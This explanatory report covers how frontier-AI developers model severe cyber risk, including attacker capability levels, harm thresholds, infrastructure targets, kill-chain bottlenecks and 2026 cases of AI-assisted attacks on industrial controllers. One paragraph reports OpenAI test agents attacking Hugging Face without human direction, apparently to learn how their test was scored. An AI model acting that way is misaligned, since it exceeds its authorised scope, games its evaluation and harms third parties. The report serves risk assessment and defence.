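# Targets, attack techniques and vulnerabilities: how threat models identify what drives severe cyber risk

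## What a cyber threat model is and what counts as a risk factor

A cyber threat model is a structured account of how someone could do harm by attacking computer systems. It sets out who attacks, what they attack, the steps they take, the weaknesses they use and the damage that follows. Threat modeling comes from cybersecurity and national security. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have adopted it because an AI system that helps an engineer find and fix a flaw in a program can also help an intruder find and use it. These companies need a way to decide which abilities of an AI system would make a very damaging attack more likely.

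The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its guidance, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, on 13 February 2026. Under the threat-modelling step "Map contributing risk factors", the Forum says developers should identify the "key variables that could contribute to severe cyber risk", which they may do by looking at particular targets, attack techniques or vulnerabilities. It suggests two sources of real-world data, the OWASP Top 10, which lists web application flaws, and M-Trends, a report on incidents handled by the security firm Mandiant. Knowing what drives severe attacks can help a developer decide which of its model's abilities deserve most concern.

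The Forum lists six other steps. Developers use established security frameworks to lay out the stages of an attack. They state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the attackers are, and which vulnerabilities are in scope. They write scenarios, typically starting from the worst outcomes and drawing on precedents such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya, a destructive worm of 2017. They work out where in an attack a model's help would matter, and look for bottlenecks, the steps whose difficulty does most to stop attackers. They match each threat to tests of the model, and they revise all of this work as they learn more about what attackers are doing.

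These steps overlap, because vulnerabilities appear in the assumptions, the scenarios and the risk factors. The Forum does not explain how a risk factor differs from an assumption. One sensible distinction is that an analyst holds an assumption fixed but varies a risk factor to see how much the expected harm changes. For example, an analyst could assume that a target has installed all its security updates, or could treat missing updates as a risk factor and estimate how much they change the expected harm.

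### Two meanings of "threat model"

Security engineers and AI researchers use "threat model" to mean different things. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research non-profit GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) note that a threat model in ordinary security work describes the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to a given target. They use the term in a sense closer to "risk model", meaning a description of the route from something an AI model can do to the damage that might follow, with an estimate of the damage's probability and size.

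A hospital's security team might write a threat model to decide where to spend its budget. It would list the criminals who might want to lock up patient records, the ways into the network and the protections along each way. An AI developer who writes a threat model about attacks on hospitals wants to know how many more hospitals would lose their records, and how much damage that would cause, if an AI model could do a certain task for anyone who asked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of this second kind of threat modelling, which considers what the AI system can do, which kinds of attacker might use it and what they would do with it. The aim is to identify the most plausible pathways to harm and the expected damages, so that the developer knows which measurable abilities can stand in for real-world risk.

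The two usages treat the target differently. The hospital's team protects one fixed target, the hospital itself, while the AI developer has to consider many possible targets. Much of the developer's work is identifying those where a successful intrusion would be disastrous. A ranking of weaknesses that works for the hospital may therefore be a poor guide for the developer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to build a threat model for AI. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how an AI model might help cause it. They can also start from something the model can do and project how people might misuse it. The Forum thinks good threat modelling usually combines the two.

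### The vocabulary of an attack

This section introduces the basic terms through an imaginary case. A hospital runs a file-sharing program on all its office computers, and thousands of other organisations run the same program. Because of a programmer's mistake, the program will run any instructions that a sender puts in a specially built message.

That mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system's design, code or operation that an attacker can use. An *exploit* is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain some effect on the system. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits take different skills, and Halstead and Righetti report that AI models acquired them at different times. Between July 2025 and January 2026, when the two were surveying experts, frontier models were already strong at finding vulnerabilities but still weak at writing exploits. Exploit writing then improved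 dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Exploits differ in what they give the attacker. Remote code execution lets an outsider run code on the hospital's machines without touching them. Local privilege escalation turns a limited account on a machine into an administrator's account, so it is useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. A sandbox escape lets code break out of the closed-off area where a system runs untrusted programs. Attackers often chain exploits because no single one gives them both the access and the permissions they need.

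A flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the vendor of the file-sharing program does not know about it. Once the vendor has known about it for some number of days, it is an *n-day*. The vendor has to write and release a *patch*, a software update that fixes the flaw, and then the hospital has to install it. An n-day can stay useful to attackers until the hospital installs the patch, and it stays useful indefinitely in an organisation that never does.

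The *payload* is the part of the malicious software that produces the effect the attacker wants. In a ransomware attack the payload encrypts the patient records, while in an espionage operation it copies them and sends them out. The same exploit can deliver either payload. Malicious software that spreads by itself from one computer to the next is called a *worm*.

All of this happens in an order. The attacker learns that the hospital runs the program, obtains an exploit, gets into one computer, gains higher permissions, moves across the network to the records server and releases the payload. This sequence of steps is the *kill chain*, and an attacker who fails at any necessary step does not reach the end. The Forum names three frameworks that help analysts describe such attacks:

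- The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, classifies the stages through which an attack progresses.
- MITRE ATT&CK classifies attackers' behaviour by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point) and technique (how).
- STRIDE, which Microsoft uses in its threat-modelling tool, classifies threats by type, such as tampering with data or denying people a service.

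### What makes something a risk factor

A contributing risk factor is a variable in a threat model whose value changes how likely or how large the harm is. Examples include the number of organisations that run the flawed file-sharing program, the time they take to install patches, and the skill an attacker needs to write a working exploit.

A risk factor differs from a cause, which belongs to a single event. If a hospital loses its records, the cause may be that a particular gang sent a particular message to an unpatched machine. Slow patching is a risk factor because it affects the thousands of attacks that could still happen.

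The Forum wants each scenario to specify a set of factors: the threat actor, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the kill chain stages and the estimated impact. A vivid scenario can persuade people that an attack is possible, but to learn which factor matters most, an analyst has to change one factor at a time and see how the damage changes.

An AI capability is something a model can do, such as writing exploits, and is distinct from a risk factor. It raises risk only by changing some factor, for instance by lowering the skill an attacker needs. If a lack of that skill was not what held attackers back, the capability may change little. Halstead and Righetti chose to study worms that destroy data partly for this reason. They argue that most people who would build such worms lack a fairly narrow ability, the development of very powerful exploits, whereas espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure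 require a much broader set of skills. If so, the same gain in exploit writing would help people building these worms more than it would help those other attackers.

Nearly every account includes four factors: actor, target, technique and vulnerability. These constrain one another so heavily that they may not be separate variables. An exploit is useless against a hospital that does not run the flawed program. A hospital that installs every patch promptly is protected from most n-days, which in turn keeps out attackers who cannot find or buy a zero-day.

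These risk factors are separate because each can change while the others stay the same. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, according to Halstead and Righetti, two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, were using them. The leak changed who could exploit the vulnerabilities, but not the vulnerabilities themselves or the computers that had them. Security can also change while the attackers stay the same. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. There were still lone hackers after that, but security had improved and they could no longer do the same.

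Technique and vulnerability are also separate factors. An attacker who persuades a clerk to give up a password gets in without exploiting any flaw in the software. The same software flaw can be a nuisance at a florist's and a danger to life in a hospital, so a threat model needs to record the target separately.

Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, separated actor from technique in this way when they studied how thieves might steal an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each was for different categories of attacker. Because a technique's feasibility depends on who is using it, the factors are separate but not independent, and any formula that multiplies them has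 to account for that dependence.

### How capable the attacker is

The term "sophisticated actor" is vague, so Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, in their RAND study. Each level describes an operation by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind it. Halstead and Righetti extended the scale from the theft of model weights to cyberattacks in general and added rough counts of the actors who can reach each level but no higher.

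| Level | Comparable team | Time and maximum budget | Examples of actors | Rough number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional expertise; no existing infrastructure | Several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with personal infrastructure | Several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
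| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure | Several months, $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year, $10 million | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, $1 billion | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

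The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The levels describe operations, and a state that can mount an OC5 operation can also mount any of the smaller ones.

The figures in the last column are rough, because they come from a pilot survey with 17 to 21 respondents per wave and count each state as one actor, however many hacking teams it employs. Still, the pattern would hold even if the figures were far off. If a step in an attack requires an OC4 operation, perhaps 15 to 55 actors in the world can complete it. A tool that brings that step within reach of an OC2 operation would enable tens of thousands more to complete it, though how many would want to is a separate question.

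This may help explain why company frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, focus on the risk of AI helping low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum adds that these groups may be the most able to cause the greatest harm.

### How much harm counts as severe

There is no agreed threshold for severe risk, but California set one in law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute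 to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The law's dollar threshold counts only damage to or loss of property from a single incident, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025). The law also specifies what the model must have done. For cyber risk, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a cyberattack "without meaningful human intervention". An attack by a gang that only took a model's advice would probably fall outside the definition, even if it did a billion dollars of damage.

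OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, sets the bar far higher. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. (Halstead and Righetti give a somewhat lower figure of more than $100 billion.) An earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same financial threshold but referred only to "many individuals". The definition may change again, since OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

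Other thresholds fall between these two. The Frontier Model Forum mentions tens of billions of dollars but concedes that developers share no standard definition. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, where an event is catastrophic if it costs tens of billions of pounds or kills more than 1,000 people. Many company documents are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

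The threshold for severe harm determines what evidence an analyst can use. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and consider them plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. By those estimates, WannaCry is roughly at California's threshold and NotPetya is well above it, although the estimates include lost revenue and other costs that the statute's wording about property may not cover. Both are far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that threshold, probably no cyberattack has ever caused severe harm, so every claim about what drives it is a projection.

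Defining severe cyber harm as at least about a billion dollars in damage includes some past incidents, but a purely financial threshold would miss other cases that matter. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, did relatively little economic damage but may have had important geopolitical effects. When a hospital cannot treat patients for a week, its repair bill does not measure that loss. A workable definition therefore also includes mass casualties and the loss of an essential service, whatever the cost in dollars.

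## Targets: where a successful attack causes severe harm

Whether an intrusion ends in a billion dollars of damage or in a bad afternoon depends largely on whose computers the attacker has entered. The Frontier Model Forum names targets as one place to look for the variables behind severe cyber risk. The usual label, "critical infrastructure", is too broad to help much, because it covers both a pipeline that supplies nearly half a coast with fuel and a pumping station for two townships. An analyst gets further by assessing five properties of a target separately:

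- *Essentiality* is what people lose when the service stops, and how soon they feel it.
- *Dependence* is the number of people and organisations that rely on the target, including those who rely on it through someone else.
- *Exposure* is how easily an outsider can reach the target's systems at all, whether over the internet, through a supplier's connection or on a USB drive that an engineer carries in.
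- *Defence* is whatever stands between reaching a system and controlling it, such as passwords, separated networks, current software and staff who watch for intruders.
- *Recovery* is the time the target needs to restore the service or provide it some other way.

Exposure and defence affect how likely an attack is to succeed, while essentiality, dependence and recovery affect how much harm it does if it succeeds. The harm from a plain outage is roughly the number of people affected, times the harm each person suffers per day without the service, times the number of days the outage lasts.

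Suppose that a day without running water costs each person $100, a figure chosen only for illustration. Damage of $1 billion would then take 10 million person-days without water. A city of five million would reach that total in two days. A town of 5,000 would take about five and a half years, and tankers would bring in water long before then. This calculation leaves out deaths and wrecked equipment, and the cost per day usually rises as an outage continues. Even so, it shows why an attack on an essential service can be unlikely to cause severe harm if few people depend on that service.

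### Exposed targets with limited reach

Small American water utilities are among the easiest essential services to attack. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by Hammer based on government records, reports that the country has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. In May 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment.

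In July 2026 attackers exploited this on a large scale. They targeted controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, that were reachable from the internet. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted more than 100 affected facilities in at least 12 states, according to Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news report. The attackers locked staff out of the controllers, and many utilities had to run their equipment by hand. In Clayton County, Georgia, water pressure fell so far that officials told residents to boil their water.

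Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reported in August that the attacks appeared to have caused only limited disruption. She also described an attack that shut a British power plant for four days, reportedly without affecting the country's wider supply. These targets were highly exposed and poorly defended, but few people depended on each one, and the water utilities' staff could switch to manual control.

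That could change, because a drop in pressure can draw untreated groundwater into the pipes, and an attacker who controlled the chemical dosing could turn an outage into a health emergency. Hammer concludes from the official record that no cyberattack has yet delivered contaminated water to an American tap. The harm from attacks on small targets also adds up when they share equipment. Someone who can take over one model of controller can take over every poorly protected unit within reach, so a threat model may need to treat the product rather than the town as the target.

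The number of controllers exposed to the internet is falling slowly. On 17 November the security firm Securin still found 791 controllers of one model reachable online, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Contractors often connect controllers through mobile modems, sometimes without documenting the connection properly, so a utility may not know that its controllers are online.

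### Shared suppliers and three large disruptions

Suppliers such as engineering firms, equipment vendors and companies that manage networks for others can have strong defences, but they often hold trusted access to many industrial sites. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns that compromising one such supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of operators. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 30% of respondents to the institute's 2026 survey named supply chain compromise as a way into industrial networks, up from 21% a year earlier. The share naming internet-exposed devices rose from 33% to 44%. These figures are self-reported, so part of the rise may reflect greater attention to the problem.

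Colonial Pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast when a criminal group called DarkSide attacked it with ransomware on 7 May 2021. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee a month later that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password. The ransomware hit the business network. Colonial could not tell whether the attackers could also reach the systems that ran the pipeline, so its own staff shut down all 5,500 miles of it. They began restarting it on 12 May, after the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. By then, drivers in the Southeast had emptied thousands of filling stations.

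DarkSide did not need to know how the pipeline worked to stop the fuel. Colonial shut the pipeline down because it was unsure how far the intruders had gone. An operator's defence therefore depends partly on its confidence that its office systems are separate from its pipeline controls. The harm was limited because the pipeline was undamaged and Colonial could restart it within days.

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American insurers, pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year, and the American Hospital Association estimated that it touched one in three patient records. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the Senate Finance Committee that criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication on 12 February 2024. They deployed ransomware nine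 days later, and UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom.

Colonial and Change Healthcare had left open much the same security gap, one that criminals routinely use to enter ordinary companies. An analyst who looked only at the technique would therefore have rated the Change Healthcare attack as a routine break-in. The damage came from market concentration, because hospitals that sent all their claims through Change could not quickly switch to another company. In a survey by the hospital association, 74% of hospitals reported effects on direct patient care. Two months after the attack, UnitedHealth said that Change was processing payments at about 86% of the earlier level. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, excluding what hospitals and doctors lost.

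One supplier's faulty software can cause widespread disruption even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals and banks ran many of the affected devices. Parametrix, a firm that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

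So a count of machines can be a poor measure of dependence. An analyst can learn a lot about dependence and recovery from the CrowdStrike accident, but almost nothing about exposure or defence, because the company already had the access an attacker would have to gain. An attacker who got into such a supplier could do worse than crash computers. The NotPetya worm, for example, began with a compromised software supplier.

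### Why industrial controllers are a special case

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumping water or generating power. An attack on OT can injure people or break machinery that takes months to replace. Recovery is then harder because data backups can't undo physical damage.

Operators struggle to keep these systems patched. A water plant has to keep pumping, so it cannot restart its computers overnight as an office can. Unexpected traffic or commands can upset the process, and even testing an update may interrupt the service. Many utilities also run equipment of several generations from different vendors. In November, the chief executive of Dragos, an industrial security company, told journalists that some companies cannot say how many devices they own or what state they are in, because individual factories and warehouses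 choose their own, according to Head Topics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, a Japanese news page. TechRadar reports that 42% of the flaws Securin found in US water equipment have no fix.

These weaknesses help an attacker reach a controller and send it commands. Causing lasting damage also takes process knowledge, an understanding of what the machinery can withstand. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. The attacks that reached machinery differed mainly in how much process knowledge the attackers had.

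At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors of a refrigeration system and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Investigators attributed the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state. Attackers have been able to send commands to controllers easily for years, but this one also knew which settings would ruin a compressor. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malicious software for attacking Israeli water plants, has a finished component for spreading by USB drive, but its sabotage functions are incomplete, and an error in how it checks its target makes it delete itself.

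Differences between industrial sites used to protect them. The Dragos chief executive said that until about 2021, substations in Washington and Tokyo had different equipment and communicated differently, so attackers had to build each destructive attack for one site. That changed with PIPEDREAM, which Dragos' *frontier ai in ot defense* describes as the first reusable framework for attacking industrial control systems. Reusable tools matter to severe harm because they let an attacker use the same development work against many targets, though they don't supply the knowledge of what would break a particular plant.

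### What AI has changed

If process knowledge has held attackers back, an AI model that can provide it would remove an important obstacle. The best-documented case so far falls short of that. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility of Monterrey, using Claude and GPT models for much of the technical work. The attacker was looking for data to steal. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, which draws on an analysis by Dragos, Claude identified one system on the utility's network as a route towards its industrial equipment and marked it as a valuable target. The attacker then tried and failed to guess the passwords, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the controls.

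In the Monterrey attack, Claude explained why a gateway mattered, which helped the attacker choose a target. Knowing which settings would destroy the machinery behind the gateway is a different kind of knowledge, and the attack never got far enough to require it. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in arguing that the model supplied the knowledge whose scarcity had kept such attacks rare.

#### The advisory on Siemens controllers

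On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. These controllers run equipment in factories, power plants, waterworks and the food industry, and some of the targeted models have safety functions. According to the agencies, attackers search for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, and use AI to write scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program.

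The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and perfecting their tools to prepare for later disruption. They also write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attack tools.

The agencies do not publish their evidence that the scripts were AI-generated or show how they measured the saving in expertise. Their advisory describes preparation for damage rather than damage already done, and Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that they do not attribute the activity to anyone. Still, their advice, which includes taking controllers off the internet, installing patches and tightening access, fits the pattern of the water attacks. The agencies also warn that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise that their controllers are exposed.

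#### Claude and an industrial controller

Researchers at the security company Forescout tested whether AI could help with a harder method, taking over a controller through a software flaw. They already had a working exploit for one controller made by the German company WAGO. They gave Claude that exploit, the software of a similar controller and a physical device to practise on, and asked it to adapt the exploit. Jones (2026) reported the results on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*.

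Claude succeeded with a lot of help from the researchers, who steered it away from dead ends, supplied missing context and switched to a stronger version of the model when early attempts failed. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days and cost $535.74. Once the exploit worked, Claude needed only 12 minutes to produce two harmless demonstrations that it could run code on the device. The researchers then asked it to build a tool for lasting remote control, and one of its attempts permanently disabled the controller.

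Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. The test covered one known flaw on one device, with expert guidance throughout, so it offers little evidence that a novice could do the same. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 rather than Anthropic's more capable Mythos, so the result is also weak evidence of what the best models can do. The exploit gave control over a device, but someone who wanted to damage a plant would still have to know what to make the device do.

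#### Planning attacks on power and water systems

Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems, tested ten AI models on planning whole attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported the findings on 21 October. Six were frontier models, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of the open-weight models came from the United States and two from elsewhere. *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian report by Key4biz, describes the test. Frenos gave each model the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal of the attack. The model had to arrange the actions into a plan, and the researchers used a simulation to check whether the plan would reach the goal.

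| Models | Share of attack plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models made 2,520 attempts at complete plans, so the gap between the top three and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is unclear. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the weaker ones lacked the ability or, for instance, refused some requests.

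The design also removed much of the difficulty of a real attack, since the models did not have to find the target, break into it or discover what they could do there. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. However, Frenos guided the models with fairly simple software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

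#### From plans to moving machinery

Booz Allen, a consulting and defence contractor, tested whether frontier models could carry out attacks as well as plan them. It built a mock factory in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices and real controllers, and told the models only which parts of the network were in scope. The models achieved all eight goals the company set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). After breaking through the outer defences, one model took just over 16 minutes to start operating in the part of the network that controls the machinery. In the last test, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

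This is stronger evidence than a good plan would be, because the models had to recover from their own mistakes on real equipment. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal means of communication. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models saved specialists days of work. Firewalls and separated networks slowed the models down, but the models often found another route. A person had to approve any physical action, and moving an arm falls short of wrecking a production line without the operators noticing in time to stop it.

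The 2026 evidence supports the claim that AI saves attackers time and some expertise in finding, understanding and reaching industrial equipment. There is much less evidence that AI makes up for a lack of process knowledge. None of the recent attacks that disrupted water utilities and the British power plant had been publicly attributed to AI by mid-October.

Operators may also be increasing their own exposure through their use of AI. Among organisations in the SANS survey that use AI in their operations, 26% had deployments that could send data or commands back to control systems, and another 26% were unsure whether theirs could.

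### How motive selects targets

Analysts can list the targets where attacks could do the most harm, but attackers choose targets by what they themselves stand to gain. As a rough model, an attack is worth attempting when *p × G > C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain to the attacker and *C* is the cost of trying. The model does not include harm to others. Exposure and defence determine much of *p* and *C*.

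For extortionists, *G* is what the victim will pay. They therefore favour organisations that have money and cannot tolerate downtime, so providing an essential service and being slow to recover make an organisation a more attractive target as well as a more harmful one to disrupt. The gain can be far smaller than the damage. UnitedHealth paid $22 million, less than 1% of the group's own costs from the attack. Criminals can therefore cause severe harm without intending to. After the Colonial shutdown, DarkSide said that it wanted money and had not meant to create problems for society.

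Some state groups instead choose targets that help them intimidate people. Small disruptions of a water supply suit this aim because they are highly visible even when they do little damage, Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin. Other state groups prepare for a future crisis. In 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years, ready to disrupt them. In 2023 an Iranian-linked group known as CyberAv3ngers was putting slogans on operators' screens. It later spent 18 months assembling tools for several makes of controller, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The group's ability may have changed more than its motive, so past restraint is weak evidence of what such a group will do later.

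AI mainly affects *C*. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that thinly defended operators may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but that this will probably change as attacks become easier to automate (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). If he is right, the number of attacks on small utilities will grow faster than the number of severe attacks, unless attackers can hit many utilities at once through shared equipment or suppliers.

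All of this assumes that a person picks the target. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had chosen it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A list of criminals, terrorists and states would not have led an analyst to consider that motive.

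## Attack techniques: which steps limit attackers

Choosing a target is easy, but disabling a hospital or pipeline takes a series of steps, and most people who want to cause such damage cannot complete them all. An analyst therefore needs to know which techniques limit attackers, as well as which ones attackers use.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Analysts add a third level of detail, the *procedure*, to ATT&CK's *tactics* (aims) and *techniques* (methods). A procedure is the particular way one attacker carries out a technique. For example, if the tactic is getting into a hospital's network, the technique might be emailing a malicious attachment to a chosen employee. The procedure might be a gang sending the accounts clerk a fake invoice from an address that resembles a real supplier's.

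Techniques are usually the most useful level of detail for a threat model. Almost every attack involves the same few tactics, so tactics do little to distinguish severe attacks from minor ones. Procedures change as soon as defenders learn to recognise them. Techniques can last for years and many attackers use them, so it makes sense to test whether an AI model can perform them.

### A ransomware attack, step by step

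Suppose a criminal gang wants to encrypt the patient records of the imaginary hospital that uses the flawed file-sharing program. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides the attack into seven steps.

The gang begins with *reconnaissance*, finding out which of the hospital's systems face the internet, what software they run and who works there. This takes hours or days and costs almost nothing, because most of the information is public. Little stops the gang at this step, although it learns less about a hospital that keeps few systems online. Spies targeting one well-guarded organisation may spend months on the same step.

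In *weaponization*, the gang prepares its tools, usually an exploit and a payload. Many criminals rent ransomware from its developers for a share of the ransom, and exploits for old flaws are often free. A new exploit for fully patched software is much harder to get. A specialist may need months to develop one, few gangs can afford to buy one, and the vendor can make the exploit nearly worthless by patching the flaw.

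In *delivery*, the attacker gets the exploit or a malicious message to the hospital, and in *exploitation*, the attacker's code runs. Email filters and wary staff stop many messages, and patches stop many exploits. A gang with a stolen password can often skip the exploit unless the hospital requires a second proof of identity at login.

*Installation* keeps the gang's software on the computer after a restart. *Command and control* is the channel through which the gang sends instructions to that software. Ready-made tools exist for both, so the gang needs only moderate skill and some rented servers. The gang's main obstacle is the hospital's monitoring software, which may detect those tools or the unusual traffic.

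The final step, *actions on objectives*, covers everything the gang does inside the network to get what it wants. ATT&CK splits this step into several tactics. The gang has to explore the network, collect passwords, gain an administrator's permissions, reach the records server and find the backups before it encrypts anything. That can take skilled people days, and the hospital may notice them at any point. At Change Healthcare, nine days passed between the break-in and the ransomware. Separated networks slow the gang, and backups it cannot reach may let the hospital refuse to pay. Someone who wanted to wreck a waterworks would also need process knowledge, meaning an understanding of how the plant operates.

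The hardest step depends on the route and the attacker. A gang may never get into a network without a stolen password, but once it has one, the work inside may be the hardest part. Unfamiliar systems are another obstacle, and AI can help attackers with them. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a suspected Chinese attacker who asked Gemini for help at many stages, from reconnaissance to removing data. The attacker was particularly interested in systems they seemed not to know well, such as cloud infrastructure.

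### What each step costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for attack steps that used to require a lot of it. They propose measuring this drop much as economists measure inflation, by tracking the costs of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

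To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued, along with records of other incidents. They chose seven kinds of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing;
- malware;
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic;
- interception of communications;
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database queries;
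- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages;
- zero-day attacks.

To find the costly steps, the team then examined Mandiant's records of real attacks and surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google. The experts assessed thirteen attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya. For each step, they estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the working days to dollars using a salary of $500,000. They counted a step as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

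| Step | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

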